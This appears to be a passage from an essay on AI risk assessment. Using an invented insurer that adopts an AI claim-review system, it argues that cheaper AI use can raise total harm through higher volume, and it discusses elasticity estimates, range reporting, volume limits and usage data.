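An assessment should measure the cost of each act that causes harm, such as refusing a claim or sending a fraudulent message, rather than the cost of each prompt, because one such act may take a single prompt or hundreds. Some developers have already tried to specify this cost. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that the AI company Magic set its cyber threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack. An early version of OpenAI's framework treated a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks. These thresholds measure a fall in cost but don't estimate how many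 attacks would follow. At an elasticity of 0.3, Magic's tenfold fall would mean twice as many attacks.

An assessor has to look at the whole act to find the total resources it takes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how Rodriguez and others did this for cyberattacks. They asked experts which steps take at least a tenth of an attacker's resources, then estimated how much AI reduces the resources needed for each.

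### An invented insurer

Suppose an insurer receives a million claims a year and pays most of them without review. Its staff review the 100,000 most doubtful claims, at a full cost of $20 each, and wrongly refuse 5,000 of them (5 per cent). An AI system cuts the cost of a review to $1 and the rate of wrongful refusals to 3 per cent. A fixed-use assessment predicts 3,000 wrongful refusals a year.

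The break-even elasticity, from the formula derived earlier, is ln(5/3) / ln(20), or 0.17. Wrongful refusals therefore exceed the old total if the insurer carries out more than about 167,000 reviews a year. If the rate stays at 3 per cent for all claims, the results are:

| Elasticity of use | Reviews per year | Wrongful refusals | Change from before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed use) | 100,000 | 3,000 | −40% |
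| 0.1 | 135,000 | 4,050 | −19% |
| 0.17 (break-even) | 167,000 | 5,000 | None |
| 0.2 | 182,000 | 5,460 | +9% |
| 0.5 | 447,000 | 13,400 | +168% |

The insurer could in principle review all million claims, which would produce 30,000 wrongful refusals.

Harm per use is uncertain too. If the insurer tested the AI on 2,000 old claims and found 60 wrongful refusals, the true rate could plausibly be from 2.3 to 3.8 per cent. The AI would then stop reducing harm at between about 130,000 and 215,000 reviews. A cautious insurer would use the lower figure or test more claims.

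### Estimating the response

The insurer can account for changes in use without predicting exactly how many reviews it will order. It only needs to judge whether the elasticity is likely to be above or below 0.17, and if it can't tell, it has no good reason to promise fewer wrongful refusals. Assuming fixed use is also a forecast, because it means assuming that the elasticity is exactly zero.

An easy way to start is to look at how use responded to past changes in cost. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites price elasticities of 0.63 to 0.94 for groups of rented cloud computers, and about 0.5 from another study. If an insurer's reviews responded similarly to a lower cost, it would wrongly refuse many more claims than before. However, businesses rent computers for thousands of purposes, while an insurer can only review the claims it receives. The insurer's own records would be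 a better guide, for example if they show how the number of reviews changed after a simpler computer system made them cheaper.

The insurer could also run a price trial, charging some branches $10 from their own budgets for each AI review and others $1. If the branches charged $1 ordered 40 per cent more reviews, the elasticity would be about 0.15, just below break-even. A short trial would probably understate the long-term response. If the insurer's elasticity grew in the same proportion as rebound in the road freight study, it would reach 0.25, and total harm would rise.

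By releasing the AI in stages, the insurer could measure the change in use without needing an elasticity. It could give the AI to a third of its branches and count reviews per 1,000 claims received in every branch. If the branches with the AI did 1.67 times as many reviews per 1,000 claims as the others, growth in use would have cancelled the gain in accuracy. The insurer should choose the branches at random so that it doesn't start with those that were already planning more reviews.

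Test scores are a weak substitute for this kind of evidence. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compared how much GPT-5.6 improved on a benchmark of professional tasks with how quickly business departments shifted their requests to the most capable models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 departments. Improvement on the benchmark therefore accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in how quickly departments shifted.

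When there is no time for a trial, the insurer can ask people to estimate the response, as SaferAI did. It should include the managers who would order the reviews, since they know more about their own plans than AI experts do. It should also ask people to estimate the factors together. Murray and colleagues note that a higher chance of success might attract more attackers, and experts who estimate each factor separately could easily miss that. The insurer's managers might likewise order more reviews once they learned that the AI was accurate.

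An elasticity is useless for an act that nobody does yet, because any percentage of zero is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the controls of a uranium processing plant. An assessor would have to estimate the number of attacks directly, from little evidence. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, recommends that assessors work through scenarios systematically instead when estimates would have unacceptably large error bars.

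### Newly reviewed claims

The table uses the same AI error rate for every claim. But the first 100,000 claims were the most doubtful, and the additional ones, 82,000 at an elasticity of 0.2, are claims that the insurer used to pay. If the AI wrongly refused 2 per cent of these additional claims, the yearly total would be about 4,640, which is lower than before. If it wrongly refused 4 per cent, the total would be 6,280. The insurer should therefore test the AI on a sample of claims that it now pays without a review, as well as on claims its staff have already examined.

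Some of the additional reviews might replace another kind of check. Suppose a quarter of them replaced an old automatic rule that wrongly refused 4 per cent of the claims it covered, and the AI wrongly refused 3 per cent of all the claims it reviewed. At an elasticity of 0.2, wrongful refusals would fall by about 360 a year instead of rising by 460. At 0.5, they would still rise by about 4,900. The insurer would do less total harm than before at up to 200,000 reviews, rather than 167,000. It should check its records to see whether the reviews do replace the old rule before assuming this.

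An insurer is responsible for how much it uses an AI system, because it decides how many claims to review. A company that sells the system to insurers has a stronger case that it shouldn't have to answer for other people's choices, but it can forecast those choices without accepting blame for them. The seller sets the price and may know how much other customers' use grew after they bought the system. An insurer or regulator deciding whether to allow the system needs that information, whoever is responsible for the growth.

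### Reporting a range

If the insurer thinks the elasticity is between 0.1 and 0.5, it should report that wrongful refusals will probably be between 4,050 and 13,400 a year, compared with 5,000 now, and that the AI reduces harm only if there are fewer than about 167,000 reviews a year. This is less reassuring than a 40 per cent reduction, but managers can act on it.

For rare and serious harms, the chance of at least one case may be more useful than an average. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a harm can be very unlikely in any one interaction but likely over a year. If one conversation in a million led a user to serious self-harm, and conversations were independent, the chance of at least one case would be 63 per cent after a million conversations and nearly 100 per cent after ten million.

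The same paper describes how an assessor could use the upper end of a range to be cautious, or the lower end to avoid regulation. Critics of numerical assessment worry that a wide range makes it easy to choose whichever end suits the assessor. An insurer that wants approval will prefer an elasticity of 0.1, and an opponent will prefer 0.5. One remedy is to agree before the tests which end of the range will determine the decision, then publish the inputs. Assuming that use stays fixed does not prevent manipulation, because it gives the insurer the most favourable result in the table without requiring the insurer to argue for it.

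The limit of 167,000 reviews is harder to manipulate because it doesn't depend on a forecast. It is the old number of wrongful refusals divided by the new rate of wrongful refusals per review. The insurer could still make that rate look too low by testing the AI on easy claims, so somebody else should choose the sample.

The assessor also has to weigh the benefits of more reviews. At an elasticity of 0.5, the insurer carries out 347,000 additional reviews. If each recovers an average of $10 in payments the insurer didn't owe, and each wrongful refusal costs a claimant $400, the insurer recovers $3.5 million and claimants lose $4.2 million through the additional wrongful refusals. If each review recovered $15, the recoveries would exceed the losses, but claimants would still bear those losses. The assessor should calculate benefits and harms for the same number of reviews. Reporting the money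 recovered from all 447,000 reviews next to the error rate per review would be misleading.

### Limits on volume

The insurer could avoid relying on a forecast by promising to carry out no more than 160,000 reviews a year. This would limit the total harm as long as harm per review didn't rise. An ordinary safety standard limits the rate of failure instead. For example, Murray and colleagues cite an American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If people flew twice as many hours, the rule would allow twice as many failures.

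Limits on use work best when one organisation orders every use and can count the total. A developer can restrict how many requests each account makes, but people may open more accounts or switch to another company's model. If anyone can download the model, the developer has no practical way to limit its use.

Developers can also restrict access, though the controls may have to be very strong. Anterola and colleagues used $1 billion of additional damage a year as a reference point. On their main estimate, access controls would have to prevent about 98.5 per cent of the harm expected under public access to keep additional damage below that level. They had no good measurements of how often attackers get past identity checks, steal accounts or evade monitoring, so they couldn't say whether any existing scheme is strong enough.

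A less rigid option is to leave some of the old cost in place. If the insurer kept a $4 human check on every review, the cost per review would fall to $5 instead of $1, and the break-even elasticity would rise from 0.17 to 0.37. At an elasticity of 0.5, the insurer would carry out 200,000 reviews and wrongly refuse 6,000 claims, compared with 13,400 without the check. It would wrongly refuse even fewer if the person checking caught some of the AI's mistakes. But the check would also make useful reviews more expensive.

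The insurer could instead limit wrongful refusals to 5,000 a year. If it improved the AI until only 2 per cent of reviews led to one, it could carry out 250,000 reviews a year. This limit rewards accuracy but also gives the insurer a reason to classify fewer refusals as wrongful, so outside reviewers would need to recheck a random sample of its decisions.

### Counting uses after release

Whichever limit the insurer chooses, it should decide in advance when to reassess. It might do so at 130,000 reviews a year, the lowest plausible break-even volume in its test, and whenever the price falls, the AI changes or managers drop a human check. The insurer should also check its elasticity estimate by comparing the actual number of reviews with the forecast. If it expected reviews to double and they rose by only a tenth, it should revise the estimate rather than wait for the rest of the growth.

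Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that observes a working AI system, continuously updates an estimate of its risk, and restricts its data, hardware or models to keep the risk within a budget. They define risk as expected harm over a period, so it depends on the amount of use. But they divide the risk among those three components and don't treat the number of uses as a separate factor. An assessor would still have to count uses to tell whether risk had risen because the system got worse or because people used it more.

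Counting is simple for an insurer with its own records, but much harder for a regulator who wants to know how often people use a general-purpose model to do something harmful. Developers now publish a lot of data on use, but much of it is shares and growth rates. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) combines data from people on individual plans, so it doesn't cover business customers. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that work fell from 51.6 to 32.2 per cent of consumers' requests, but the number of work requests would still have grown if total requests had risen by more than 60 per cent.

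OpenAI's figures for businesses have a similar gap because they don't include growth in the number of users. According to Newsroom America, weekly requests per active user rose 3.5-fold for the most capable models and 1.4-fold for all models between April and November 2026. If the number of active users had doubled, total weekly requests to the most capable models would have risen sevenfold.

Anthropic's reports have become more detailed. For its March report, Anthropic (2026) sampled one week of Claude use in February, which can show what people do with Claude but not how quickly each use is growing. For the June report, Anthropic (2026) took larger samples, separated conversations from requests sent by other companies' software, and published monthly results. Assessors can now see more easily which kinds of use are growing as a share of the total, but they would also need the total to estimate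 the number of uses of each kind.

Outside data can serve as a rough check. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* measures visits to chatbot websites, but web traffic doesn't include requests that software sends directly to a model. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that American businesses' spending on AI, as measured by the payments company Ramp, rose by 1.65 per cent in October. But if the average price had dropped by 10 per cent that month, use would have risen by about 13 per cent.

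Companies that insure businesses against AI failures may get better data, because they need it to set premiums. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calculates expected loss as severity times probability times usage. It suggests that insurers automatically record the number of requests or tokens, as car insurers record driving data. Because the number of requests per review can change, an assessor would also need a log of completed reviews and refusals.
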